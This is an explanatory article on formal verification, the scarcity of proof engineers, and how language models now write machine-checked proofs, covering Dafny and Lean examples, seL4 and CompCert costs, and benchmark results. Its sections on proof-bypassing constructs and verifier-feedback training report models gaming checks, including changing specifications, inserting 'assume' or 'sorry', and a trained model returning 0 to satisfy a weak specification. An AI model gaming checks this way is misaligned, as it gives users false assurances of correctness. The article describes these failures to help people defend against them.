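# Can language models replace scarce verification engineers?

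## What do verification engineers do, and why are there so few of them?

Formal verification means proving, with an argument that a machine checks, that a program has a stated property for every input the statement covers. The formal statement of what the program must do is called its specification. Over the past few decades, small groups of specialists, called verification engineers or proof engineers, have verified an operating-system kernel, a C compiler and several cryptographic libraries this way. The software industry still rarely uses the method, because the proofs are long and few people can write them. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now write many such proofs, and in 2026 small teams used them to verify software that would once have taken years to verify. Writing proofs is only part of a verification engineer's job, so whether the models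 can replace these specialists also depends on the rest of the work.

### One small function

Take a function that returns the largest element of a list of whole numbers. In Dafny, a programming language with a verifier built in, it looks like this:

```dafny
method Largest(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures m in a
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |a| ==> a[i] <= m
{
  m := a[0];
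  var k := 1;
  while k < |a|
    invariant 1 <= k <= |a|
    invariant m in a
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < k ==> a[i] <= m
  {
    if a[k] > m { m := a[k]; }
    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, which is what the function may assume about its input. Here it may assume that the list is not empty, since an empty list has no largest element. The two `ensures` lines are the postcondition, which is what must be true of the result `m`. It must occur in the list, and no element may exceed it. Both conditions are necessary. For the list 2, 5, 3, the number 2 meets the first condition and 9 meets the second, but only 5 meets both.

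Suppose the programmer had started the running maximum at 0 instead of at the first element. Every test on a list with a positive number would pass. On the list −3, −1, the function would return 0 instead of −1, but a tester would notice the error only if she thought to try a list of all negative numbers. She can't test every list, because there are about 8 × 10²⁸ different lists of just three 32-bit integers. *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase (Experience report)* (2026) notes that, for software in general, unit tests show correctness for the cases someone specified, while a proof covers all possible execution paths.

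The proof does this by reasoning about the loop instead of running it. The lines marked `invariant` are loop invariants, statements that are true before the loop and after every pass through it. The important one here is that none of the first `k` elements exceeds `m`. It holds at the start, when `k` is 1 and `m` is the first element. If it holds for some `k`, it also holds for `k + 1`, because the loop body compares the next element with `m` and keeps the larger. When the loop stops, `k` equals the length of the list, so the invariant implies the postcondition. If `m` mistakenly starts at 0, the proof fails at the first step, because 0 might not be in the list, and Dafny rejects the program without anyone having to think of testing negative numbers.

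### Modelling and specifying

Verifying a real system involves four jobs: modelling it, writing the specification, constructing the proof, and updating all three when the code changes.

The small example needs almost no modelling, because Dafny's designers had already defined what each statement of the language means, and because a Dafny list of this kind cannot change while the loop is running. In C, a list sits in memory that another part of the program may overwrite, so proving anything about C code requires a mathematical account of the language, of memory, and of as much of the hardware as the proof relies on. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program prescribes. Sandrine Blazy, who worked on it, told ETAPS, a group of European software conferences, that a realistic semantics for C was one of the first challenges. Leroy's *Formal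 verification of a realistic compiler* describes some of the choices this involved, such as modelling memory as separate blocks and a pointer as a block plus an offset. Under this model, reading past the end of an array counts as the program "going wrong" and cannot return whatever is stored next to it.

No proof can confirm that such a model matches the real language or the real chip. The model belongs to the trusted base, which is everything unproved that a proof's meaning depends on. Leroy thought the semantics of the source and target languages were perhaps the most delicate part of CompCert's trusted base. The trusted base has more items for seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that runs with unlimited access to the hardware. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware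 were correct, and proved the rest. Deciding what to assume is an engineering judgement, and they openly said that they had based theirs partly on the resources they had.

Writing the specification means deciding what the system ought to do and expressing it in logic. For the seL4 kernel, this was a 4,900-line document that describes what every system call does, including how programs encode the arguments, but not how the kernel does it. Practitioners find this work hard. Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025), in *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, interviewed 30 practitioners and analysed 29 of the interviews. Eleven of the 29 regarded verification as feasible only where the requirements are well defined. Others found it difficult to write a specification that was strong enough to be worth proving but still feasible to prove. One interviewee said that transcribing what the user intends,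 rather than the proof, was "the bottleneck".

### Constructing the proof

Engineers use two families of tools here, and the two demand rather different skills.

The main proof assistants are Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and Lean. In each, the engineer states a theorem about the program and then proves it step by step. Each step is a command called a tactic, such as "argue by induction on the length of the list" or "rewrite this expression using that lemma", and the assistant displays what remains to be proved. Leroy explains that Rocq's tactics build a complete proof, which a small program called the kernel then rechecks, so the soundness of the result does not depend on the tactics. The seL4 team used Isabelle, and Leroy used Rocq. Lean is newer. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) traces it to 2013 and, in a discussion of mathematics, calls it the most widely used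 and scalable proof assistant.

The skill lies in breaking a theorem into pieces small enough to prove. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers do this on seL4. To prove one theorem, an engineer introduces auxiliary lemmas and unfolds definitions, sometimes through several levels. Later proofs reuse these lemmas, so a good deal of an engineer's expertise is knowledge of one project's lemmas. Engineers who use Rocq may also have to adapt algorithms to its functional language. Leroy wrote the verified parts of the CompCert compiler in that language, so he had to rework textbook algorithms that update data in place.

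Much of the thinking goes into finding invariants, which is far harder for a kernel than for a loop over a list. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150. Some are easy to state, such as that the idle thread is always in the idle state. Others apply throughout the design, such as the rule that if one object refers to another, the kernel can trace the reference back from the second to the first. The delete operation depends on that rule for cleanup. The engineer has to show that every kernel operation preserves every invariant, including operations that seem unrelated to it.

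With an automated program verifier such as Dafny, or Verus for the language Rust, the engineer doesn't write tactics for a proof like the one above. She annotates the code, the tool turns the annotated code into logical conditions, and an SMT solver, a program that automatically decides whether many kinds of logical formula can be satisfied, tries to prove them. In *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, Wayne explains that a specification in Isabelle is an independent theorem, while one in Dafny is a set of assertions embedded in the code. A Rust programmer can therefore start using Verus in a language she already knows.

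She needs to learn how to diagnose a failure. When the solver returns no answer, the code or the specification may be wrong, an annotation may be missing, or the solver may have had too many facts to search through. An interviewee of Brugger and colleagues complained that a saturated solver can no longer prove that one plus one equals two. The remedy is to hide facts from the solver and supply them when they are needed, which amounts to doing part of the proof by hand. Twelve of the 29 practitioners named the proof itself among the hardest parts of the work. Nine of those twelve used automated verifiers and four used proof assistants, which is about a third of all participants who used automated verifiers and a quarter of those who used proof assistants. The numbers are too small to rank the tools, but they give no sign that automation had removed the difficulty.

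Oliveira, Mendes and Carreira surveyed 31 users of Dafny and similar languages for *What Challenges Do Developers Face When Using Verification-Aware Programming Languages?* (2025) and found that 64.5% struggled to design a proof strategy the verifier would accept. Most reported no particular trouble with loop invariants, which is a little surprising given the attention they receive. However, 18 of the 31 were beginners, who mostly work with small loops.

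### Maintaining it

A proof covers only the version of the code it was written for, so it may need repair when the software changes. Klein and colleagues report how much work this took while the seL4 kernel was still growing, and the amount had little to do with the size of the change. A new system call that bundled together a few existing ones took a day to design and write, and less than a week of one person's time to verify. Adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces took several person-months to build and between one and a half and two person-years to verify again. A small optimisation to the way programs reply to messages changed less than 5% of the code, but it broke assumptions that many invariants depended on, and repairing the proof took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort.

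Proofs need continual maintenance. *Proof Engineering*, by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the seL4 kernel, reports more than 700,000 lines of proof about the kernel. It describes a team that updates these proofs for new features, new processors and new releases of Isabelle, and that has clients, deadlines and technical debt like any other software team. Twelve of the 29 practitioners in the interview study raised proof maintenance as an open problem. Eight complained that proofs break for no good reason after a slight change to a definition elsewhere.

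### What seL4 and CompCert cost

When the team finished in 2009, seL4 had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly. The proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C and was 200,000 lines of Isabelle long, which would fill roughly 3,500 printed pages according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*.

The breakdown of effort needs a word about method. The developers first wrote the kernel as a prototype in Haskell, a functional language. A translator turned the prototype into an "executable specification" inside Isabelle, and the developers then rewrote the kernel by hand in C for speed. The proof has two stages: the executable specification does what the abstract specification prescribes, and the C code does what the executable specification prescribes. Klein and colleagues give these figures:

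| Task | Effort |
|---|---|
| Haskell prototype, with design, documentation and testing | about 2 person-years |
| C implementation | about 2 person-months |
| Abstract specification | about 4 person-months |
| Executable specification (setting up the translator) | 3 person-months |
| Proof tools, libraries and language frameworks | about 9 person-years |
| Proof from abstract to executable specification | 8 person-years |
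| Proof from executable specification to C | under 3 person-years |

The last three rows add up to the 20 person-years that people usually quote. Building the kernel took 2.2 person-years, so proving it took about nine times as much work. Nearly half of the proof effort went into tools and libraries that a later project could reuse. The team expected that a similar kernel would take only 6 person-years to prove, or 8 including building the kernel.

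The four months listed for the specification understate the work it took. While proving that the executable specification matched the abstract one, the team made some 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the executable one, and about half of these changes involved bugs in the algorithms or the design. Much of the work of getting the specification right therefore appears under "proof" in the table. This affects any estimate of how much effort a machine saves by taking over the proofs.

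Before verification of the C code started in earnest, student projects and a port to another type of processor had exposed 16 defects. Verification found another 144 that ordinary use had missed. Many were typing errors, and many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

CompCert took less work than seL4. Its first version took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq. By Leroy's count, 14% of those lines define the compiler's algorithms, 10% give the semantics of the languages involved and 76% are the correctness proof. The difference in effort is probably due in part to the structure of the two programs. A compiler is a chain of separate passes, so Leroy could prove each one in 1,500 to 3,000 lines and then combine the results, whereas the parts of a kernel all depend on one another. CompCert kept growing after the first version. Leroy's *Verifying a compiler* (2011)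 gives 50,000 lines and 4 person-years, and *Formal Verification of Compilers*, a set of lecture slides from Portland State University, gives about 100,000 lines and 6 person-years by 2018. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 149,038 lines in the modules that one expert ported to Lean in about six weeks by directing language-model agents.

seL4 needed roughly 20 lines of proof for each line of code, and recent systems written for Verus need 10 or fewer. These ratios are not directly comparable, because the systems use different programming languages and a ratio of line counts doesn't show how much each proof establishes. Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's designers, objected on his blog microkerneldude to a published table that set these ratios side by side as if they measured progress.

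The patterns are clearer within one family of projects. *Productivity for proof engineering* (Staples, Jeffery and colleagues, 2014) found that effort rose linearly with the number of lines of proof across nine projects connected with seL4. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Measurement and Estimation* reports that the length of a proof grew with the square of the length of its statement across 15,018 lemmas from seL4 and a public archive of Isabelle proofs. Together, these findings suggest that a statement twice as long takes about four times as much effort to prove, though the first pattern comes from whole projects and the second from single lemmas. If that is roughly right, it explains why teams verified small kernels but not large ones.

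### How many there are

There appears to be no good census of verification engineers. The one commonly cited headcount comes from *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025), a blog post forecasting that AI will bring verification into the mainstream. Kleppmann estimates that "maybe a few hundred" people in the world know how to write proofs like seL4's, and calls the figure a "wild guess". It counts only people who can write proofs of that kind, so it may leave out some who can get a small Dafny program through the verifier.

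Other evidence is indirect. Brugger and colleagues, who have good contacts in the field, approached 56 practitioners and recruited 30, from 17 institutions. They describe the community as relatively small. Of the 30, 14 were students, mostly doctoral, and 13 were senior researchers. Only three described themselves as software developers or proof engineers, and 17 helped to develop a tool that they also used. Recruiting through academic contacts skews a sample towards academics, but the result is consistent with a field in which the people who use the tools are largely the people who build them. To find survey participants, Oliveira and colleagues collected 28 LinkedIn profiles of people in the United States with software and formal verification skills, and the contact details of 26 Dafny contributors who had made them public. These were mailing lists, so neither number is a count of the people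 in the field.

Searching for the job title "verification engineer" would not settle the matter either, because it would mix people who do formal proof with the verification staff the chip industry has long employed. Much of the chip staff's work is not proof. SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* reports that 35% of chip designs used formal property checking.

The sources agree more closely about training. Kleppmann thinks the work requires doctoral-level training. Nineteen of the 29 practitioners in the interview study said the great expertise it requires holds back adoption, and nine thought it calls for a different way of thinking from ordinary programming. Much of the craft has never been written down, and *Code to Qed, the Project Manager's Guide to Proof Engineering* (2024) describes proof development as relying heavily on intuition and expertise. The supply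 of newcomers may also have been shrinking. Garavel and colleagues' *2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* noted that "verification engineer" was emerging as a job title, but also that many universities were cutting back formal methods courses, probably because people considered them too difficult. It also noted that companies were moving engineers with this expertise to other priorities, including artificial intelligence.

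Verification specialists are also not interchangeable. *Formal Verification Has Become Essential*, from Galois, an American company that works in the field, likens the field's infrastructure to that of a "guild craft" and points to dozens of incompatible formalisations of C and its surroundings, each with its own idioms. An engineer who has spent years on seL4's Isabelle proofs is only partly prepared for a project in Verus.

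Some employers are hiring verification engineers. In *Formal Verification Engineer at Reilabs*, Penciak (2025) advertised for Lean users interested in program verification and cryptography. In *Consultants to work on Aeneas verification tool*, Ho (2026) sought part-time or full-time consultants, funding permitting, for a toolchain that Microsoft uses to verify its cryptographic library SymCrypt. Proof engineers there are meant to work alongside the product team and keep pace with its releases. These two advertisements prove little more than that such jobs exist. Figures on vacancies, pay or how long posts stay open would show whether employers want more specialists than they can find, but such figures seem to be missing.

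It is unclear how far this small number is a shortage. Kleppmann argues that for most systems the expected cost of bugs is lower than the cost of proving them absent, and that users bear much of the cost of bugs anyway, so few companies have had a reason to hire verification engineers. Ten of the 29 practitioners mentioned the same calculation as a barrier, and 22 said that the criticality of the software decides whether verification is worth doing. On this view, there are few verification engineers because there has been little work worth paying them for, and few students learn a difficult trade that offers little work. Where verification is worth paying for, the lack of engineers is a problem, and the American defence research agency DARPA is trying to reduce the need for them. Its PROVERS programme is looking for ways to fit formal methods into conventional development so that regular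 developers can use them without intensive training.

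## How does a language model produce a proof that a machine accepts?

A model rarely writes a long proof correctly on the first attempt. In most current systems, a program runs the proof checker on each attempt and returns any error messages to the model, which tries again until the checker accepts the file or the system reaches a set limit.

Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, describe a typical loop of this kind for Dafny, with a budget of 20 attempts per problem. Each round goes as follows:

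1. The model receives the file with its specification, the name of the method to verify, and notes from earlier rounds. It returns the whole file with loop invariants, assertions and lemmas added, and with the program itself if that was missing too.
2. A script checks that the original preconditions and postconditions are still there, and searches the file for constructs that bypass the proof.
3. Dafny tries to prove the file correct. It reports each condition it could not prove, with the line number, and can sometimes supply values that violate the condition.
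4. A second language model reads the file for kinds of cheating that the script would miss.
5. If any check fails, the complaints go back to the first model with its last attempt in full and a summary of the lessons from all earlier attempts.

Most of the improvement came in the first five rounds when the model only had to restore missing annotations, but later rounds continued to help when it also had to write the program.

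### The largest element again

Suppose the model receives the method `Largest` from the previous section without its loop invariants, and returns this:

```dafny
method Largest(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures m in a
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |a| ==> a[i] <= m
{
  m := a[0];
  var k := 1;
  while k < |a|
    invariant 1 <= k <= |a|
    invariant m in a
  {
    if a[k] > m { m := a[k]; }
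    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

The program is correct and both invariants are true, but Dafny rejects the file because it cannot prove the second postcondition. In the forum question *dafny fails to prove max element in integer array*, a programmer with a similar method got the message "a postcondition might not hold on this return path".

Dafny cannot determine in advance how many passes the loop will make. According to the official guide to Dafny, after a loop it can use only the facts that the loop condition is false and the invariants hold. Here, that means `k` equals the length of the list and `m` is somewhere in the list. For the list 2, 5, 3, these facts allow `m` to be 2, even though no real run ends that way.

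The error message identifies the postcondition that failed, not the invariant that is missing, so the model has to work that out. The guide recommends working backwards from the postcondition. The postcondition is about all `|a|` elements, and the loop stops when `k` reaches `|a|`, so the natural guess is the same statement with `k` in place of `|a|`:

```dafny
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < k ==> a[i] <= m
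```

Dafny now has to prove the three steps explained in the previous section: the invariant holds on entry, each pass preserves it, and it implies the postcondition when the loop stops. The SMT solver checks each step by looking for a counterexample. For the last step, it looks for a list, a `k` and an `m` such that the loop has stopped, the invariants hold, and some element still exceeds `m`. It proves that no such combination exists, so the postcondition holds for every list. Dafny must also prove that the loop ends, which it does here by guessing that `|a| - k` shrinks with every pass. It then accepts the file.

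Sometimes a repair causes a new error. If the first attempt had lacked the line `1 <= k <= |a|`, Dafny would have reported that `a[i]` in the new invariant might lie outside the list. The same thing happens in the guide's example of searching an array.

In larger proofs the solver may run out of time, which doesn't reveal whether the statement is false or the solver is overloaded. Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026) encountered both problems in *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*. Their proof of the Lengauer–Tarjan algorithm, which analyses the paths through a graph, still had 36 timeouts after they hid some definitions from the solver. Hiding all of them and supplying the necessary facts through separately proved lemmas removed every timeout and cut the solver's work by a factor of about 15. In seven other cases, where no such technique had helped, the statements turned out to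 be false.

### The same task in Verus and Lean

In Verus, the loop and its invariants would look much the same, but the list would be a Rust list. Rust's ownership rules prevent ordinary code from changing a list while a function holds a read-only reference to it, so the model needn't prove that the list stays the same. But a Rust `u64` has 64 bits, unlike Dafny's `int`, which has no upper limit, so the model may also have to prove that a sum does not overflow. For example, the Fibonacci function in Verus' *Calling unverified code from verified code* has a precondition that the result fits into 64 bits.

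The model may also have to write ghost code, which exists only for the proof. *Diversifying to Verify* (Yu and Martins, 2026) gives the example of a variable that records which part of the input a loop has already processed. Verus removes ghost code before compiling the program. It also separates specifications, proofs and executable code, and the model must follow the rules for each.

In Lean, the program and the theorems about it are usually separate, and the model writes the proof steps itself. This function goes through a list while keeping the largest number so far, and the theorem states that the result is never smaller than the number it started with:

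```lean
def largest : Int → List Int → Int
  | m, []      => m
  | m, x :: xs => largest (max m x) xs

theorem start_le_largest (xs : List Int) :
    ∀ m, m ≤ largest m xs := by
  induction xs with
  | nil => intro m; simp [largest]
  | cons x xs ih =>
    intro m
    simp only [largest]
    exact Int.le_trans (Int.le_max_left m x) (ih (max m x))
```

The proof is by induction on the list. If the list is empty, the result is `m` itself. If it begins with `x`, the function continues with the larger of `m` and `x`, which is at least `m`. By the induction hypothesis `ih`, the rest of the list cannot lower that value, and the last line chains the two inequalities. A full proof would need two more theorems, one for each postcondition of the Dafny version. Lean can display what remains to be proved after every step, so the model can get feedback partway through a proof.

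### Which mistakes matter

Mistakes inside a proof waste time and computing power, but they don't make a wrong program pass. If the model had written `a[i] < m` instead of `a[i] <= m` in the invariant, Dafny would have rejected it on entry to the loop, since `m` starts as `a[0]` and `a[0] < a[0]` is false. If the model had written `m >= a[0]`, which is true but too weak, Dafny could not have proved the postcondition. Dafny relies on an invariant after the loop only if it can prove that invariant. A proof assistant also reports an error if a model cites a lemma that doesn't exist.

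An accepted proof can be trusted only if the checker is right. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, Isabelle's designers kept the code that must be trusted to a minimum. Dafny and Verus require somewhat more trust, because an error in the solver, or in the translation of the program into logic, could make them accept a false statement.

The statement being proved has no such protection. If the model deletes the second postcondition of `Largest`, the one-line body `m := a[0];` verifies, even though it returns 2 for the list 2, 5, 3. The same body verifies with both postconditions in place if the model changes the precondition to `|a| == 1`. Both proofs are valid, but neither is about the function the user wanted.

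Yu and Martins therefore settle the specification before the proof attempts begin. Their system may then repair the program and the annotations, but not the specification, because unrestricted repair can produce a program that "verifies for the wrong reason". This helps only if the specification was right to begin with. For `Largest`, a lemma in Debian's *maximum.dfy*, a file from Dafny's test suite, provides a partial check. It states that any two numbers meeting both postconditions are equal, and Dafny proves it without help. The postconditions therefore allow only one answer for each list.

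### Constructs that bypass the proof

Dafny, Verus and Lean all have constructs that make the checker accept something without proof. These are the main ones:

| System | Construct | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | `assume` | Treats a condition as true from that point on |
| Dafny | `{:axiom}` | Accepts a declaration's specification without proof |
| Dafny | `{:verify false}` | Switches verification off for a declaration |
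| Dafny | `{:extern}` | Assumes that code outside Dafny meets its specification |
| Verus | `assume`, `admit` | Accepts a condition, or whatever remains to be proved |
| Verus | `external_body`, `assume_specification` | Accepts a function's specification without checking its code |
| Lean | `sorry` | Stands in for a missing proof |
| Lean | `axiom` | Adds a statement to the logic without proof |
| Lean | native evaluation | Trusts the result of compiled code |
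| Lean | `debug.skipKernelTC` | Skips the kernel's check |

The failed first attempt at `Largest` would have passed verification if the line `assume forall i :: 0 <= i < |a| ==> a[i] <= m;` had followed the loop. The shorter line `assume false;` would make any program pass, since everything follows from a false statement.

These constructs have legitimate uses. An engineer may put `sorry` in place of one lemma while working on another. A verified Rust program usually has to call unverified library code, and someone must state what that code does. The guide to Verus lists such assumptions because the correctness of the whole program depends on them. However, a system that retries until the checker accepts will also keep a file that passes by assumption, and training a model on the checker's verdict rewards such files. Teachers have the same problem with students, and Saarland Informatics Campus'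 *Setting up Verus, documentation, and how to submit take-home exercises* bars students in a Verus course from adding axioms or using `assume` or `admit` in the code they submit.

A text search finds most of these constructs, but it can miss a changed definition. If the postcondition of `Largest` were `IsLargest(a, m)`, with the details defined separately, the model could redefine `IsLargest` as always true without changing the postcondition. To prevent this, Wesselink and colleagues lock every definition that the specification depends on, including those in libraries. AxDafny's script checks that the new file contains the original preconditions and postconditions, but that check alone would let the model add a precondition such as `|a| == 1`. The second model or the final evaluation would have to catch that.

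Lean's reference manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones. The editor's check mark beside a theorem is not sufficient evidence of a proof, because it appears even if the theorem relies on a lemma left unproved with `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` reveals such gaps by listing the axioms the theorem depends on, which should include none beyond Lean's three standard ones. For proofs from an untrusted source, the manual recommends a tool called comparator. The user writes a trusted file that states the theorem without proving it. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in isolation, checks that its theorem and all the definitions behind it match the trusted file, and allows only approved axioms. It can also check the result with several independently written kernels.

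### Training on verifier feedback

The loop described so far leaves the model unchanged, but developers can also use the verifier to train it. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled several attempts at each problem and adjusted the model towards those that scored above the group's average. If the score is simply pass or fail and every attempt fails, no attempt scores above the average and the model learns nothing.

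They therefore gave partial credit. Before an attempt starts, their system counts the conditions to be proved in each of five categories: postconditions, preconditions of called functions, safety (such as staying within an array), loop invariants and termination. If a category has N conditions and the verifier reports e failures, the attempt scores r = (N − e)/N for it, or zero if e is larger than N. The overall ratio Ω is the weighted average of these scores:

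Ω = (sum of w × r) / (sum of w)

When the model has to write both code and proof, postconditions have weight 1 and termination has weight 0.25. Suppose an exercise has two postconditions and one termination condition, and an attempt fails one postcondition, as the first version of `Largest` did. Then Ω = (1 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1)/1.25 = 0.6. An attempt that doesn't compile gets zero.

A complete proof earns a bonus of 2, and there are penalties for cheating. The resulting order is:

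| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Verified, but with a changed specification | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Something assumed instead of proved | −2 or less |

The system fixes the number of conditions in advance, so a model can't raise its score by adding easy ones, such as the invariant `true`. When the task is only to write the annotations, the system also tests whether they are strong enough to prove the intermediate facts in a hidden reference proof.

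During training, the model had up to 20 turns per problem, in which it could run the verifier, run the program or submit an attempt. It could also call a second model, trained only to write annotations, to finish the proof. On small Dafny programs kept out of training, for which the model had to write both the code and the proof, this training raised the share that verified from 66.1% to 93.5%. Training with a pass-or-fail reward instead raised it to 71.0%, and training the model to imitate reference proofs lowered it to 53.2%.

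Partial credit can also go wrong. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) at first gave some credit for programs that compiled but did not verify, and the model drifted towards short templates that compiled. It also learned to return 0 wherever the specification required only a non-negative number. Tan then had another language model grade the specifications and kept 1,149 of 2,334 exercises. In a later experiment with a larger model, Tan allowed four attempts per exercise, multiplied the reward by 0.75 for each extra attempt needed, and deducted half a point for bypassing the proof. This worked better and roughly tripled the share of unseen exercises that verified.

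People have to supply a scoring rule, an audit that is hard to fool, and hundreds of exercises with sound specifications. They also need a lot of computing power. Tan's first run alone called the verifier about 200,000 times.

### Searching, retrieving and delegating

Tree search suits proof assistants, where a proof consists of separate steps. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies it to seL4's Isabelle proofs. A small model takes the current proof state, meaning the available assumptions and the remaining goal, and suggests several next steps. Isabelle tries each one. If a step fails, a program keeps the step's lemmas and tries other tactics, or keeps its tactic and tries similar lemmas. Other tools discard states for which they find a counterexample. The search continues from the state that the model rates as most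 promising, and if it gets stuck, Isabelle's automatic prover Sledgehammer tries to finish the proof.

The setup needs software that exposes Isabelle's proof states, and existing proofs to train on. He and colleagues replayed human proofs and recorded the state before each step, so a five-step proof gave five training examples. The states matter because many seL4 proofs are little more than a list of tactics, which on its own shows little of what each tactic achieved. For one three-step proof, the general models Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 identified the theorem as coming from seL4, but misused a project-specific tactic and cited lemmas that don't exist. Newer general models may do better.

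Retrieval addresses the problem of invented lemmas. Before the model writes anything, a program searches a library for relevant lemmas or similar proofs and adds them to the prompt. Someone has to build and maintain that library. DafnyPro, an earlier system, used proof hints that its developers had collected by hand. Without them, its success rate on a standard set of Dafny programs was about ten percentage points lower, according to Breen and colleagues. AxDafny did better than the full DafnyPro without any such library, but the two systems used different models, so the comparison doesn't show how much retrieval helps. Retrieval probably doesn't suit seL4, according to He and colleagues, because a new module often has no comparable proofs to retrieve, and poor matches can make the model's proofs worse.

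The remaining approach is to give a general coding agent a whole lemma or algorithm and let it decide what to look up, run and rewrite. Wesselink and colleagues used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to verify 37 published algorithms in Dafny. The agent turned each publication into pseudocode and a specification, generated the program in Dafny and Python, and tested the Python version on random inputs. It also tested its invariants this way before starting the proof.

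One of these tests would have exposed the missing invariant in `Largest`. On the list 2, 5, 3, a real run reaches `k` = 2 with `m` = 5. The test changes `m` to another value that the invariants allow, such as 2, and continues the run. The loop ends with `m` at 3, which is smaller than 5, so the invariants are too weak to imply the postcondition. The test proves nothing about the program, but it can save the agent from a long attempt at an impossible proof.

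This approach needs no training data and no model of its own, but it took considerable preparation. Wesselink and colleagues wrote a ten-step procedure and tools that find the parts of a proof that take a lot of computation. They also set limits on memory and time, and added checks for changed specifications and unproved assumptions. As a form of retrieval, the agent could consult a repository of lemmas and lessons from earlier proofs. A human supervisor had to approve the pseudocode and specification of each algorithm before the agent could start on the proof. The supervisor then watched its progress, and sometimes told it to change strategy or suggested a proof technique.

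## How far have the benchmarks moved, and what do they measure?

Between September 2025 and October 2026, scores on several benchmarks of machine-written proofs rose from below 50% to nearly 100%. In most of these benchmarks, the model is given a finished specification and must write a proof, or a program and a proof. The rise therefore mainly reflects progress in constructing proofs, the third of the verification engineer's four jobs.

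### Small programs with a given specification

DafnyBench, from 2024, consists of 782 Dafny programs with their loop invariants and assertions removed. The model is given the program and its specification and must add enough annotations for Dafny to accept the file, as in the repair of `Largest` in the previous section. In June 2024 the best model, Claude 3 Opus, succeeded on 68% of the programs. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., 2025) reports 96% on the same test with newer models.

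That figure pools all the models they tried, so a program counts as solved if at least one model solved it. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 89%. For example, if one model solves tasks 1 to 6 out of ten and another solves tasks 4 to 9, each scores 60% but their pooled score is 90%. Pooling is a legitimate way to obtain proofs, since the verifier identifies the attempt that worked, but it overstates what any one model can do. The newest score for a single system appears to be 92.7%, which Breen and colleagues reached in June 2026 by running Gemini 3.1 Pro in AxDafny, their repair loop.

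Bursuc and colleagues also built a much larger benchmark for vericoding, in which the model receives only a formal specification and has to write both the program and the proof. It has 12,504 specifications: 7,141 in Lean, 3,029 in Dafny and 2,334 in Verus. They come from programming exercises, earlier benchmarks and the documentation of mathematical libraries, and language models translated many of them from one language to another. Most tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code. The main experiment left out tasks that failed quality checks, along with 4,006 Lean tasks with weaker specifications. Nine models had five attempts at most of the remaining tasks:

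| Language | Tasks | Best single model | All nine models pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The abstract of the paper gives the pooled figures, as it does for DafnyBench.

The Lean scores are now out of date. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) reran 423 of the Lean tasks, from three groups where the nine models together had solved between 12.9% and 44.2% of tasks. GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of the 423. There seems to be no similar rerun of the Dafny and Verus tasks.

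### Attempts, tools and models

Better models explain only part of Yao's result. When Yao used the original procedure without extended reasoning, the newer closed American models did about as well as their predecessors. Scores rose sharply when the model could search Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and work in a loop of up to 50 calls. AxDafny's score also depends on its loop, since Gemini 3.1 Pro verified only 68.5% of DafnyBench in a single attempt.

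The effect of feedback is easiest to see in *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,006 problems from the programming-contest sites LeetCode and Codeforces. Each has an English description, a Verus specification, a Rust program and a proof. In one task, the model is given the specification and program and must write the proof. GPT-5.5, the best of ten models, succeeded on 13.8% of problems in a single attempt. On a sample of 200 problems, it succeeded on 20.5% with ten independent attempts, but on 48.5% with ten rounds of repair using Verus' error messages.

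Five months later, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) reported a complete solution of this task in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*. They used a slightly different version of the benchmark, with 1,007 problems, and translated its programs and specifications into Lean, which produced 1,325 theorems. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them in about 35 hours, at a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 per proof. It could submit each proof up to 40 times, with unlimited Lean runs between submissions, but Lean accepted 71% of the proofs on the first submission.

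Serbanuta and colleagues built the verifier they were testing, so their results call for some caution. Lean's kernel checked every proof, so the translation is the main possible source of error. The researchers ran 658 of the translated specifications against the benchmark's test cases and had agents review the others, some only by sampling. They found none that was wrong or too weak. They also gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task for the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. It proved 49 of them within ten attempts, including 18 on the first, so the switch to Lean cannot explain most of the improvement.

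The choice of model still matters. On ten of the Lean theorems, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 failed all 43 attempts. Its successor, Haiku 5.5, proved eight of the ten at its lowest reasoning effort and all ten at every higher setting.

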